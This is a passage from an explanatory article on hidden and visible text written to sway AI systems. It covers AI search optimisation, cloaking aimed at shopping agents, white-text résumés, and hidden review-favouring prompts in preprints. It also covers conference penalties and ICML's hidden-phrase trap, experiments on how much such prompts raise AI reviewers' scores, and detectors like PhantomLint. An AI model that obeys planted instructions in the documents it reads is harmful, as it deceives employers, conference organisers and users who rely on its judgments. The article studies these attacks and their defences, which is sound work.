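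Recognising a violation is harder. Nestaas and colleagues point out that a site claiming to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" is likely to do well when users ask for that, even if the claim is false. Matching the words people search for is accepted practice in SEO, so Google would have to check whether the claim is true. A planted comment is no easier to identify, because it reads like real advice.

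It is also difficult to penalize the right party. If a company pays strangers to praise it on a forum, a manual action against the forum would mostly hurt other people. A penalty against the company would let competitors get it punished by planting conspicuous praise for it, as with negative SEO. Search Engine Journal reported in June that Google had not said how it would enforce the rule.

Google can still remove spam before its AI summarizes search results. It describes its AI features as "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems", according to TechWyse's *Google Publishes First Official AI Search Optimization Guide*. A page that Google has removed from its index should therefore be much less likely to appear in an AI Overview. But the policy applies only to Google Search, so the page's owner could still try to influence ChatGPT.

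### Files and pages for machines only

Search engines stopped relying on the keywords meta tag because visitors never saw it. Site owners are now writing for machines again, most visibly in llms.txt, a text file that describes a website and lists its important pages for language models.

Google was inconsistent about llms.txt across its products. In May 2026 it added a check for the file to Lighthouse, its tool for testing websites. Within days, Google Search published a guide advising site owners to ignore the file, as TechWyse reported. On 15 June Google said that llms.txt neither helps nor harms a site in Google Search, and that owners could keep it for other services.

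Google ignores llms.txt when ranking pages, as it does the keywords meta tag. If the file affected rankings, a shop could use it to call itself the most trusted in the country, and no customer would see the claim and object.

The comparison is weaker for a program that uses llms.txt only to find pages. Most visitors never see a sitemap either, but Google accepts sitemaps because they point to pages that its crawler then reads. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) could likewise use llms.txt to find a shop's returns policy. It would be vulnerable only if it relied on the file's description without checking the pages.

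The guide also told site owners not to bother splitting up their text, rewriting it specially for AI, or arranging inauthentic mentions on other sites. Search Engine Journal suggested judging this advice separately for Google Search and for everywhere else, and considered autonomous agents a different case again. Chen and colleagues' results support some caution about applying the advice beyond Google, since shorter paragraphs did help on several other systems.

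Some companies have gone further than providing files that a program can ignore. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which Microsoft found hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" links. The prompts were meant to steer the user's assistant towards recommending particular companies.

A site can also give AI agents their own version of a page. This can be harmless, for instance if a shop leaves out menus and animations but keeps the same products and prices. It becomes cloaking if the agent is shown a lower price or a better warranty than the customer will get. The technique is the same as with a search crawler, but the user may be easier to deceive, because someone who asks an agent to compare ten shops may see only its summary and not the pages themselves, as they would after clicking on a search result.

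Google's rule against cloaking doesn't clearly cover a site that shows different content to another company's shopping agent, because Google's definition mentions only users and search engines. Google also has no influence over site owners who don't care about their Google ranking.

The existing measurements cover pages cloaked for search crawlers. In Chen and colleagues' test, some of these pages got through retrieval, but few reached the final answer, often because their text had little to do with the question. This result is not very reassuring, because a page cloaked for a shopping agent could be entirely relevant and differ from the real one only in the price.

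### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to detect unnatural text with perplexity filters (unrelated to the search engine), which measure how hard a text is for a language model to predict. These filters work well against attacks made of strange strings of characters. But *GEO-Bench* (2026) found that every method that rewrote pages in ordinary language made them more predictable than the originals, so the rewritten pages passed the filter.

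The same study used a language model to detect the rewriting. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6% of unaltered pages, the detector caught about 75% of the pages with added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those rewritten in a more authoritative tone. That false alarm rate would also be far too high for use across the web.

Li and colleagues tried to make the ranking itself resistant. Their system, GEO Defender, starts with a reranker, the program that chooses which retrieved pages the model will read. They trained it on pairs of an original page and a rewritten version, and on pairs of the rewritten version and another honest page. The change in a page's position is

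$$r(d) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(d)}{\pi_0(d)}$$

where $\pi_0(d)$ is the share of the total weight that the old reranker gives page $d$ among the candidates, and $\pi_\theta(d)$ is its share after training. If a page's share falls from 20% to 5%, $r$ is about −1.4. Training lowers $r$ for rewritten pages relative to honest ones. It also keeps $r$ similar for the two honest pages, so that their order stays roughly the same.

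The second part of GEO Defender is written advice for the model that produces the answer. Another model compiles the advice by comparing cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed.

The researchers tested five models on 616 cases. In each case, one of ten candidate pages had been rewritten by one of seven GEO methods, and the reranker passed five pages to the model. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

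| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages, compared with an answer without manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 90% |
| Perplexity filter | 44% | 87% |
| Fixed warning to the model | 36% | 72% |
| Retrained reranker only | 10% | 99% |
| Written advice only | 10% | 78% |
| Reranker and advice | 5% | 87% |

A general warning made the model less likely to use any source, honest or not. The retrained reranker worked much better. Adding the advice halved the remaining manipulation but reduced the use of honest pages by 12 percentage points, so an operator might reasonably prefer the reranker alone. On average across all five models, the full system cut the use of rewritten pages from 50.3% to 6.2%, and answer quality barely changed.

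These figures do not show how often the defence denied a citation to a page that deserved one. The rewritten pages contained the same facts as the originals, and some of the originals would have deserved a citation. A defence that only cancelled the effect of the rewriting would leave a page cited as often as before. GEO Defender was trained to rank rewritten pages below other relevant pages, which is closer to a penalty than to discounting. The seven methods were also not adapted to get around the defence, although it worked against four methods that were not used in its training.

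Tang and colleagues recommend looking at accounts instead of individual articles, because the network changed its writing style but kept copying titles and posting in coordinated bursts. They suggest that AI companies treat pages from one coordinated group as a single piece of evidence, so that 50 accounts praising a bicycle would count about as much as one. This resembles how search engines handled link farms, and nobody has to judge whether a particular article is sincere.

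The researchers have not tested how such a defence would affect AI answers, but they did check how well their rule identified the accounts. In a sample of 72 Bilibili accounts, about one in 13 of those the rule assigned to the network did not belong to it. The rule also flagged 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles, and the researchers had to exclude those outlets.

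## Hidden text in résumés and research papers, up to 2026

A company that wants to influence an AI search answer first has to get its page retrieved. Job applicants and scientists can skip this step because they send their files straight to the evaluator. Some hide text in those files. In hiring, this began with hidden keywords, as it did on the web.

### White fonting

White fonting means adding keywords to a résumé in white text. According to Business Insider, applicants usually copy large chunks of the job advertisement into the résumé, shrink the font and turn the text white. They are targeting applicant-tracking systems, the software that employers use to collect and sort applications. Some of these systems search for keywords, much as early search engines did. Applicants have an advantage over web spammers because they can find the words the employer wants in the advertisement.

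White fonting is older than AI screening, but it is hard to tell by how much. In December 2024, Fortune reported that the trick had been around for years and that applicants were reviving it to get past AI. Freddie Rohner, a résumé writer at the job site iHire, said that job seekers had been looking for ways around applicant-tracking systems ever since the software appeared "decades ago". Both accounts were given after AI screening was already in the news. They are fairly good evidence that white fonting came first, but they don't reliably establish when it began or how many people did it.

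People in the hiring business disagree about whether hidden text in résumés works. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, quoted in *Jobseekers are using white font on résumés to battle AI, tech filters*, said that it worked on some systems but might account for only 10 or 15% of the variation between accepted and rejected résumés. Hiration's *Does the white-text resume hack actually work?* says that it doesn't. Hiration sells résumé tools, so it gains if applicants give up on free tricks, but its reasoning is plausible. Tracking software extracts the words without their colour, so a recruiter who opens the extracted version can see the hidden text. Web spammers ran less risk of being noticed, because visitors see the page itself and not the search engine's copy of its words.

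### From keywords to instructions

In October 2024, half of the companies surveyed by Resume Builder were using AI in hiring, and 70% expected to by the end of 2025, according to Fortune. If the AI is a language model, an applicant can try hiding an instruction in the résumé instead of keywords.

In early 2023, researchers showed that hidden text could influence a language model. The security specialist Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, thought the first example came from Mark Riedl, who got Microsoft's Bing to describe him as an expert on time travel. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, credits Arvind Narayanan, who used hidden text on a personal web page to make Bing repeat false information in March 2023. Job applicants soon tried the same thing.

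Suppose an applicant for an accounting job hides the words "audit" and "payroll" in a résumé. These words are claims about the applicant that may be true, and a recruiter can ask about them in an interview. They are useless for the next application, to a hospital that screens for different words. A hidden instruction for a language model to recommend the applicant makes no claim that anyone could check, and the applicant can send the same file to the hospital. The instruction may have no effect, however, because it adds no matches in a program that only counts keywords, and a language model may ignore it.

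A hidden instruction to a screening model is also harder to excuse than a list of skills in white text, because the list could be left over from a clumsy edit, but the instruction is written deliberately.

Even the rate of about 1% that Duke University reported for résumés with hidden instructions could affect who gets interviews. An employer with 300 applications would receive about three such résumés. If the prompts worked and the model picked ten people for interviews, those three applicants could take almost a third of the places. The 1% leaves out applicants who hide only keywords in white text, because keywords contain no instruction. Any count of hidden prompts also depends on what the screening software recognises.

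Careers and recruiting experts told Business Insider that white fonting was risky because recruiters may notice it. But employers seldom tell applicants why they were rejected. If a recruiter catches an applicant using hidden text, the applicant may conclude that the competition was strong and send the same file elsewhere. If the software flags an applicant by mistake, the applicant gets no chance to explain. Google, by contrast, notifies a site's owner when it imposes a manual action.

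### Hidden prompts in preprints

Scientists have a similar reason to write for a model. Peer reviewers, who assess papers for journals and conferences, are usually unpaid and often overworked, and some have a chatbot do the work. Lin cites an estimate that AI substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT's release.

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including KAIST in South Korea, Waseda in Japan, and Columbia in the United States. Most of the papers were in computer science, and all were on the public archive arXiv. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* confirmed one case directly, a prompt in white text just below a paper's abstract.

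Lin searched for similar wording on 7 July and found 18 papers. He sorted the instructions into four types:

| What the hidden text asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both | 2 |
| A review that followed a detailed outline, with major strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention | 3 |

The 18 papers contained only six different texts, one of which combined two of the others. Lin takes the repetition as a sign that authors were sharing the wording with one another. He is probably right, but his method exaggerates the repetition, because a search for known phrases misses any text that an author wrote in new words.

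The idea may have come from people trying to warn against it. In *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traced it to a social media post by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper by Rui Ye and colleagues the following month, both written to expose the weakness. The longest prompts in Lin's catalogue play down a paper's faults in much the same way as the text Ye's team tested.

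Lin calls his count a lower bound. A hidden prompt is most useful to authors while their paper is under review, and conferences don't publish the files that reviewers receive. An author can add the prompt for the reviewers and delete it before posting the paper. The known cases come from authors who didn't delete it, or who forgot that arXiv keeps old versions. The computer scientist Nil Mamano adds in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that arXiv encourages authors to upload the source files for their PDFs. Anyone can download these files and read the hidden text, along with the command that turns it white.

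Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites, including SSRN and bioRxiv, or in published papers. Computer scientists may have been the first to try hiding text in papers, but the difference could be partly that the evidence is easier to find on arXiv.

### Was it a trap?

One author, an associate professor at KAIST, told Nikkei Asia that the hidden prompt was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Another, a professor at Waseda, defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who used AI where conferences banned it.

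Mamano interviewed another author, who remained anonymous and made the same defence at more length. This author had once had a paper rejected after a review that appeared to be written entirely by a chatbot. The reviewer did not answer follow-up questions, and the editors did not assign a replacement. The author compared the hidden prompt to putting hot sauce in your own lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since neither affects anyone who follows the rules.

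The grievance sounds genuine, but the wording Lin found doesn't fit the defence. Hot sauce hurts the thief and reveals who it was, while a hidden request for praise does neither. Reviewers often write favourable reviews without AI, so a favourable review isn't evidence that the reviewer used it, and an author who receives one has little reason to complain. The hidden request instead harms researchers with competing papers, who may have done nothing wrong.

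An author who only wanted to expose a reviewer's use of AI could have hidden a request for something useless or absurd. Lin suggests asking for a review of a different paper, and Mamano suggests asking for a risotto recipe. All 18 papers in Lin's catalogue contained requests that would help their authors.

Mamano's interviewee answered that a trap has to be subtle, because a reviewer who receives a risotto recipe will notice it and delete the hidden text. But a prompt can be subtle without being flattering. For instance, it can ask for a particular made-up citation, which the reviewer would overlook and the author could report to the editors. The interviewee admitted that they had thought about neutral wording only afterwards.

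Rumours of hidden prompts may deter reviewers from using chatbots, but neutral prompts would deter them just as well. The defence also requires a ban on AI, which not every evaluator has. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began giving every paper submitted to its 2026 conference an official AI review, without a score, in addition to the human ones, so an author who hid a request for praise there would not be catching anyone breaking a rule.

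Some authors may not have meant to cheat. Lin thinks their motives ranged from naive copying to calculated manipulation. He classes the prompts as a "questionable research practice", a category that doesn't require proof of intent, while ICML took a stricter view.

### What conferences and publishers did

ICML's *Publication Ethics* has included a statement on hidden prompts since 11 July 2025. It calls them scientific misconduct if they are meant to get a favourable review from a language model. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use such models, but it did not accept this as an excuse, reasoning that an author who offers a bribe is guilty even if the reviewer is not supposed to take bribes. The statement allows hidden prompts meant to detect AI use.

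ICML's organisers learned of the problem only after they had chosen that year's papers. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but did not revoke the acceptances, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. They contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board. By contrast, at least one major conference rejected a paper by Mamano's interviewee for misconduct, although its policies did not explicitly mention hidden prompts.

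For 2026 the rules became more explicit and the penalties heavier. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection, which it defines as inserting text intended to manipulate language models. It now mentions a favourable review only as an example of an author's aim, so the rule seems to cover the neutral traps that the 2025 statement had excused. ICML may reject all of an author's submissions, including those of co-authors who did not know about the prompt. It also collects offenders' names and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask.

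Punishing people who did not know about a hidden prompt is harsh, but it gives co-authors a reason to check the file. Mamano's interviewee had added the prompt without consulting the other co-authors. Unlike with link spam, a competitor cannot normally plant a hidden prompt in somebody else's submission, so there is less danger of something like negative SEO.

The handbook for NeurIPS (2026), the other leading machine learning conference, likewise prohibits prompt injection and "other attempts to manipulate reviewing". NeurIPS recognises a grey zone in which authors adjust their visible text to get a more favourable assessment from a language model. It prescribes no penalty for this and only tells reviewers who are allowed to use AI that some authors may have done it, partly to protect authors "who wrote their papers for people and not for machines". Search engine optimization raised the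 same dispute, and the organisers are no better able than Google to tell whether an abstract was written for clarity or to influence a model.

ICML's rules specify who investigates a suspected violation but don't describe an appeal process. Under NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024), the programme chairs investigate and recommend a sanction, and the board decides by majority vote. The accused can appeal to an ethics and grievance committee before the sanction takes effect. Sanctions can include a ban from future conferences and a report to the author's employer.

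An appeal may not get a paper reinstated. Under the NeurIPS handbook, people accused of plagiarism or collusion can respond, but the chairs' decision is final because time is short. Google can lift a manual action once the owner has repaired the site, but an author cannot repair a file that reviewers have already read, and a conference meets only once a year.

Journal publishers have focused on whether reviewers may use AI. In July 2025 Elsevier prohibited it in peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed some use, and 22% gave no guidance. Rules on hidden text in manuscripts have come more slowly. South Korean guidelines now ban hidden prompts, according to the September headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

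### A retraction in November 2026

Readers found a hidden prompt in a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal, sixteen months after Lin found none in published papers. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported on 19 November that the publisher had retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies.

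The five authors confirmed that they had inserted the prompt in a revised version of the manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). They had put it in the data availability statement, and nobody at the journal removed it before publication. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, drew public attention to it.

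Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case. Nick Brown, who investigates errors and misconduct in research, searched a preprint for a word that such instructions often contain. He found a tiny text box inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph behind it. The version that a journal later published doesn't have the text box, which supports Lin's suspicion about missing evidence.

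Brown needed only a search engine and his PDF reader's search function, so detection can take very little effort when an author uses familiar wording. Finding the prompt does not establish whether it influenced a reviewer in either case, but *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports experiments in which hidden instructions raised the scores that AI reviewers gave.

### When organisers hide the text

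ICML's 2025 statement had not ruled out hidden prompts that detect AI use, and in 2026 the organisers hid such a prompt in every submission. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and findings.

The conference had two policies for reviewers. One banned language models completely, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine.

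The organisers then compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In the PDF, they hid an instruction for any language model to include both phrases in its review. The dictionary allows more than 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer who wrote without a model would be very unlikely to use both chosen phrases by chance. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time.

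The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. That was about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but the total includes reviews by people allowed some use of AI, so the share among those under the ban must have been higher. The count also misses reviewers who rewrote the model's text or discovered the instruction. If the models followed the instruction in exactly 80% of cases, the 795 reviews would imply about 1,000 reviews in which the reviewer gave a model the PDF and kept its wording.

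ICML deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. ICML requires submissions to name a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in return. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role for papers still under consideration. They received the heaviest penalty: ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 had no such paper, so ICML could not penalize them this way. A counterfeit shop with no honest business is also hard to punish because it has little to lose.

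The safeguards were stronger than those of most spam detectors. A person checked every flagged review, partly to rule out reviewers who had only pointed out the hidden text. The organisers did not use general AI-text detectors, which judge whether writing resembles a model's. They calculated a 0.0001 probability that they had wrongly flagged any review by someone under the ban. At the error rate of the 2006 spam classifier of Ntoulas and colleagues, 20,000 honest reviews would lead to about 260 false accusations.

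The marker is much more reliable than a spam classifier because the organisers chose the signal and kept it secret, while a classifier has to rely on whatever traces the spammer leaves. The calculation does not make the penalty fair to everyone, since a rejected paper usually has authors who did not write the offending review. Agarwal and colleagues say they are judging only whether a reviewer broke an agreement, not the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

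A search engine's disguised crawler is a similar covert check, and it stops working once cloakers recognise it. ICML's method was publicly known for almost the entire review period and still caught hundreds of users, though Agarwal and colleagues concede that it probably caught only the most careless. Cloakers run businesses that depend on avoiding detection, while a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot is trying to save time.

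A disguised crawler leaves the page unchanged, but ICML added hidden instructions to authors' papers. This relied on the same weakness in language models that dishonest authors exploit. Training models to ignore all hidden instructions would stop authors from manipulating careless reviewers this way, but it would also stop the organisers from catching those reviewers.

NeurIPS adopted the approach later in 2026, and scientists objected, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). NeurIPS had hidden instructions to use stock phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write unprompted. The risk of false accusations therefore depends on how many phrases the organisers require and how they check the matches. The organisers declined to discuss the details because that would make the method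 less effective. Google gives the same reason for keeping its ranking signals secret.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap presuming bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, replied that he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything in peer review. He said people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without any effort. Shah was defending his own project, and neither man offered a survey of reviewers.

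A more practical problem is that reviewers may wrongly blame authors for the hidden text, as Auer did. He sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make the text visible. When he found a prompt in the first of the eight NeurIPS papers he was reviewing, he assumed the authors had put it there and recommended rejecting the paper. He withdrew the accusation only after finding a prompt in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss theirs online. The NeurIPS committee says it has told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers. A reviewer who lowered a paper's score without mentioning the hidden text to anyone would not have received that message.

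## Experiments on AI reviewers and the detection of hidden prompts, 2025 and 2026

To test whether hidden prompts influence AI reviewers, researchers have given language models the same papers with and without hidden text and compared the reviews. Most used submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews and rejected papers, so they could also check the human reviews.

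### The baseline problem

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, first tested a prompt that authors had hidden in real preprints. They added it to two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked GPT-4o five times to rate each paper out of 10. The ratings averaged 8.7 and 8 with the hidden prompt, and 8.3 and 8 without it. An author who saw only the reviews of the manipulated papers would probably have concluded that the prompt worked. Those reviews also listed weaknesses, although the prompt had asked for none.

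A lenient AI reviewer can make a hidden prompt look either stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose a model accepts nine of ten papers without hidden text and all ten with it. Someone who looks only at the manipulated papers may credit the prompt with all ten acceptances, though it changed one decision. Comparing the acceptance rates shows a rise from 90% to 100%, which may make the prompt seem weak even though there was only one rejection it could reverse. With a strict model that normally accepts one paper in ten, the same prompt might change nine decisions.

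Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, got around this by pushing the ratings in both directions. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers from ICLR 2024 three times: unaltered, with added text meant to raise the rating, and with added text meant to lower it. These are the shares of ratings at "borderline accept" or better for six of the models:

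| Model | Unaltered | Text meant to raise the rating | Text meant to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time. The favourable text had almost no effect on Mistral Medium because the model was already accepting nearly everything, but the unfavourable text controlled its verdicts completely.

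Llama and DeepSeek look robust, but they often gave ratings that are not on ICLR's form, such as 4. DeepSeek did this in 70% of its reviews. Keuper suggests that models which follow instructions precisely may also be easier to manipulate. If so, the models that resisted in 2025 were mostly ones that a busy reviewer would not have wanted to use, because they followed instructions less precisely.

### Stronger prompts

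Collu and colleagues then wrote their own prompts and hid them in 26 rejected ICLR papers. They collected reviewing instructions from four academics and ran every combination of paper and instructions ten times, so each average covers 1,040 reviews. GPT-4o rated the unaltered papers 7.93 on average. The two hidden prompts meant to raise the rating brought the average to 9.79 and 9.01. The largest possible gain was 2.07 points, and the better prompt achieved 90% of that.

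In further tests, the prompts that authors had used either had no effect or worked less well than the researchers' own. A determined author could therefore do more than tests of those prompts show, though most authors had achieved less by then than the researchers did.

Collu and colleagues also tested three other systems, though they tried OpenAI's o3 on only two papers. Success with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 depended heavily on tailoring the prompt to the model. Newer models have since replaced all four.

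Two of the team's other prompts were traps, meant to leave a mark in the review that would prove the reviewer had used AI. One worked in 78% of GPT-4o's reviews and the other in 35%. The trap that ICML's organisers used worked more than 80% of the time on most models.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on a much larger set of 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Human reviewers had given these papers an average rating of 5.70. The model's average was 1.16 points higher, at 6.86, and adding a hidden prompt similar to those in the preprints raised it by another 0.35 points, to 7.21.

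GPT-5-mini's ratings exceeded human ratings most for weak papers. ICLR papers that humans had rated 3.5 received 2.48 points more from the model, while those rated 7.5 received 0.34 less. By the researchers' count, the model rated 479 of 500 rejected papers (95.8%) acceptable, but this includes papers it gave a 5, which ICLR's form describes as a borderline rejection. GPT-5-mini gave a 5 to about 15% of the 991 ICLR papers, or roughly 149. Even if all of those were rejected papers, it gave about two-thirds of the rejected papers a 6 or higher.

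The reviewer's own instructions had a larger effect than the hidden prompt. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act as the most critical member of the committee, the share of ICLR papers it rated 8 fell from 50% to 7%, and the average rating fell by about a point. A conference could use such an instruction to correct overly generous ratings, but lower ratings also leave more room for a hidden prompt to raise them.

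Prompts aimed at one part of the review worked better than a general request for praise. GPT-5-mini never gave a perfect 10 in the ordinary reviews, but with a hidden prompt it did so in 30% of cases, compared with 57% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Another prompt got GPT-5-mini to list only one weakness 30% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 81%. This suggests OpenAI had made its newer model harder to manipulate, though far from immune.

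### Tests on models of 2026

Several of the same researchers tested 12 models in May 2026. For this study, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, hid one widely reported instruction in 898 papers. They dealt with the baseline problem by looking only at papers that a model had rated below 8 without the prompt. These are the results for six models on about 300 papers from NeurIPS 2022:

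| Model | Released | Rated 8 or higher without the prompt | Of the rest, rating rose | Of the rest, rating reached 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 72% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 56% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 52% | 79% | 63% |

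The newest model in the table is one of the easiest to manipulate, so an evaluator cannot assume that a recent model is safe. Manipulation succeeded far more often against both Google models than against OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which is older.

The small effects on GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be smaller than they look. A second review of the same paper can come out higher by chance, and Li and colleagues counted the ratings that rose without subtracting those that fell. The large effects are too big to explain this way, but they vary with the papers reviewed. With GPT-4o-mini, 96% of ratings rose for the NeurIPS papers but only 26% for papers from ICLR 2025.

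GPT-5.4 was also tested against only one instruction, which the press had quoted widely and OpenAI may well have trained it to ignore. When the researchers tried other wordings on Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest controlled nearly every rating, while the weaker ones had much less effect. Repeating the instruction made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4's result is therefore encouraging about the prompts that authors copy from one another, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one.

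*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) tested four complete review systems, in which a model reads a paper in several steps or several models discuss it. The researchers hid text in 50 rejected papers and had the systems review them, using older models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and versions of GPT. The simplest system wrote reviews without ratings, so another model estimated the ratings from the text. The hidden text raised these estimates from 6.88 to 9.30. The researchers' own system seemed much more robust, since its average rating rose only from 6.44 to 6.70.

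Individual scores changed much more than that small average, in both directions. The system noticed the hidden text in 8 of the 50 papers and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation. If those eight papers each lost 4 points and the other 42 each gained about 1.1, the average gain would be 0.26, as reported, and the spread of the changes would almost exactly match what Teo and colleagues found. Other patterns could also fit the numbers, but an author who used this hidden prompt clearly risked a lower score.

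### Comparing the file with the printed page

An evaluator can look for hidden text without knowing whether the text would affect a review. A program can extract the characters stored in a PDF, or it can use optical character recognition (OCR) to read the letters in an image of the page. White text on a white page appears in the extracted characters but not in the OCR output.

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a detector based on this difference. It first divides the document into blocks of text and uses a small language model to find passages that resemble ten typical phrases from hidden prompts. For each suspicious block, it works out which part of the page the block occupies, makes an image of that part, and runs OCR on it. It raises an alarm if

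$$S \cap (E \setminus V) \neq \varnothing$$

Here $E$ is the set of words extracted from the block, $V$ is the set that OCR can read, and $S$ is the suspicious passage. In words, part of the suspicious passage is in the file but not visible on the page.

Wu and Davison used the same subtraction to measure cloaking in 2005, counting the words that a crawler received but a browser did not. Murray acknowledges the connection and cites a 2017 cloaking detector as a forerunner. One copy of a submitted PDF is enough, because the file does not change between visits as a web page can.

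The detector examines the smallest possible part of the page because some papers quote hidden prompts openly, as Murray's own paper does. If it compared whole pages, it could miss hidden text whose words also appeared in a visible quotation on the same page. OCR can also pick up faint text that people cannot see, so PhantomLint first blurs areas of low contrast.

Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. It found the hidden prompt in all 26 files made for the test, which used nine ways of hiding text. It also found at least part of the prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one, including 65 résumés. It raised no alarm for six documents with visible prompts. The remaining 3,257 documents were the papers accepted by ICML in 2025. PhantomLint wrongly flagged three of them (about 0.09%) because OCR had failed on tiny print or unusual letters.

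The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for common phrases, several of which are also on PhantomLint's list. An instruction in unfamiliar words might never reach the OCR step. Collu and colleagues found that they could hide a prompt from a simple word search without making it ineffective. The results for the ICML papers are also inconclusive. The organisers had reported a handful of hidden prompts among them, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the program may have missed them.

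Murray could have run OCR on every block and dropped the list of phrases. This would have caught new wordings, but it would have taken longer, and any OCR error could have caused a false alarm.

Even with the list, PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. ICML received roughly 25,000 submissions in 2026, judging by its report that 497 papers were about 2% of the total. Checking them all would take one such laptop about 20 days, or 20 laptops about a day. At Murray's error rate, a person would then have to check about 23 false alarms. This is little work for a conference of that size, although the organisers would have to scan the files before hiding any of their own traps in them.

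*ChatGPT* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) combines the same comparison with a second check. The system makes small changes to a paper, has a model review each version, and treats large differences between the reviews as a sign of manipulation. This second check could catch an injected instruction that is visible on the page, but it needs several reviews of every paper, and reviews of a paper that hasn't been manipulated can also vary.

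A simpler defence is to give the AI reviewer only the image of the page. Keuper found in 2025 that ChatGPT received white and tiny text from an uploaded PDF, but Google's Gemini web service did not, apparently because it worked from images. Gemini 2.5 Pro readily followed the added text when Keuper supplied it as text, so the same model can be safe or vulnerable depending on how it receives the file. Supplying both the image and the text is not enough, since the system that noticed only 8 of 50 manipulations had received both.

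### Persuasion in plain sight

These comparisons miss visible text written to get a better rating from the judge, because that text is the same in the file and on the page. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such text. They had an AI agent revise more than 500 recent preprints. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion and similar parts and rephrase the description of the methods, but it could not change the experiments, figures, equations or results. After each revision, an AI reviewer commented on the paper, and the agent used the comments to revise it again, for up to eight rounds.

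The ratings rose by 1.21 points on average, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, all of which are now old. GPT-5-mini's ratings rose by 0.91 points, more than twice the 0.35 that Zhu and colleagues got from a general hidden prompt. But its ratings started at 5.12 in this study and 6.86 in theirs, so they also had more room to rise in response to the visible changes.

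Some of the gain may be luck, because ratings vary from one review to the next and the agent kept a new version only if it was rated higher than the previous best. When the researchers tried a single rewrite, the two Claude models' ratings rose by only about 0.3 points.

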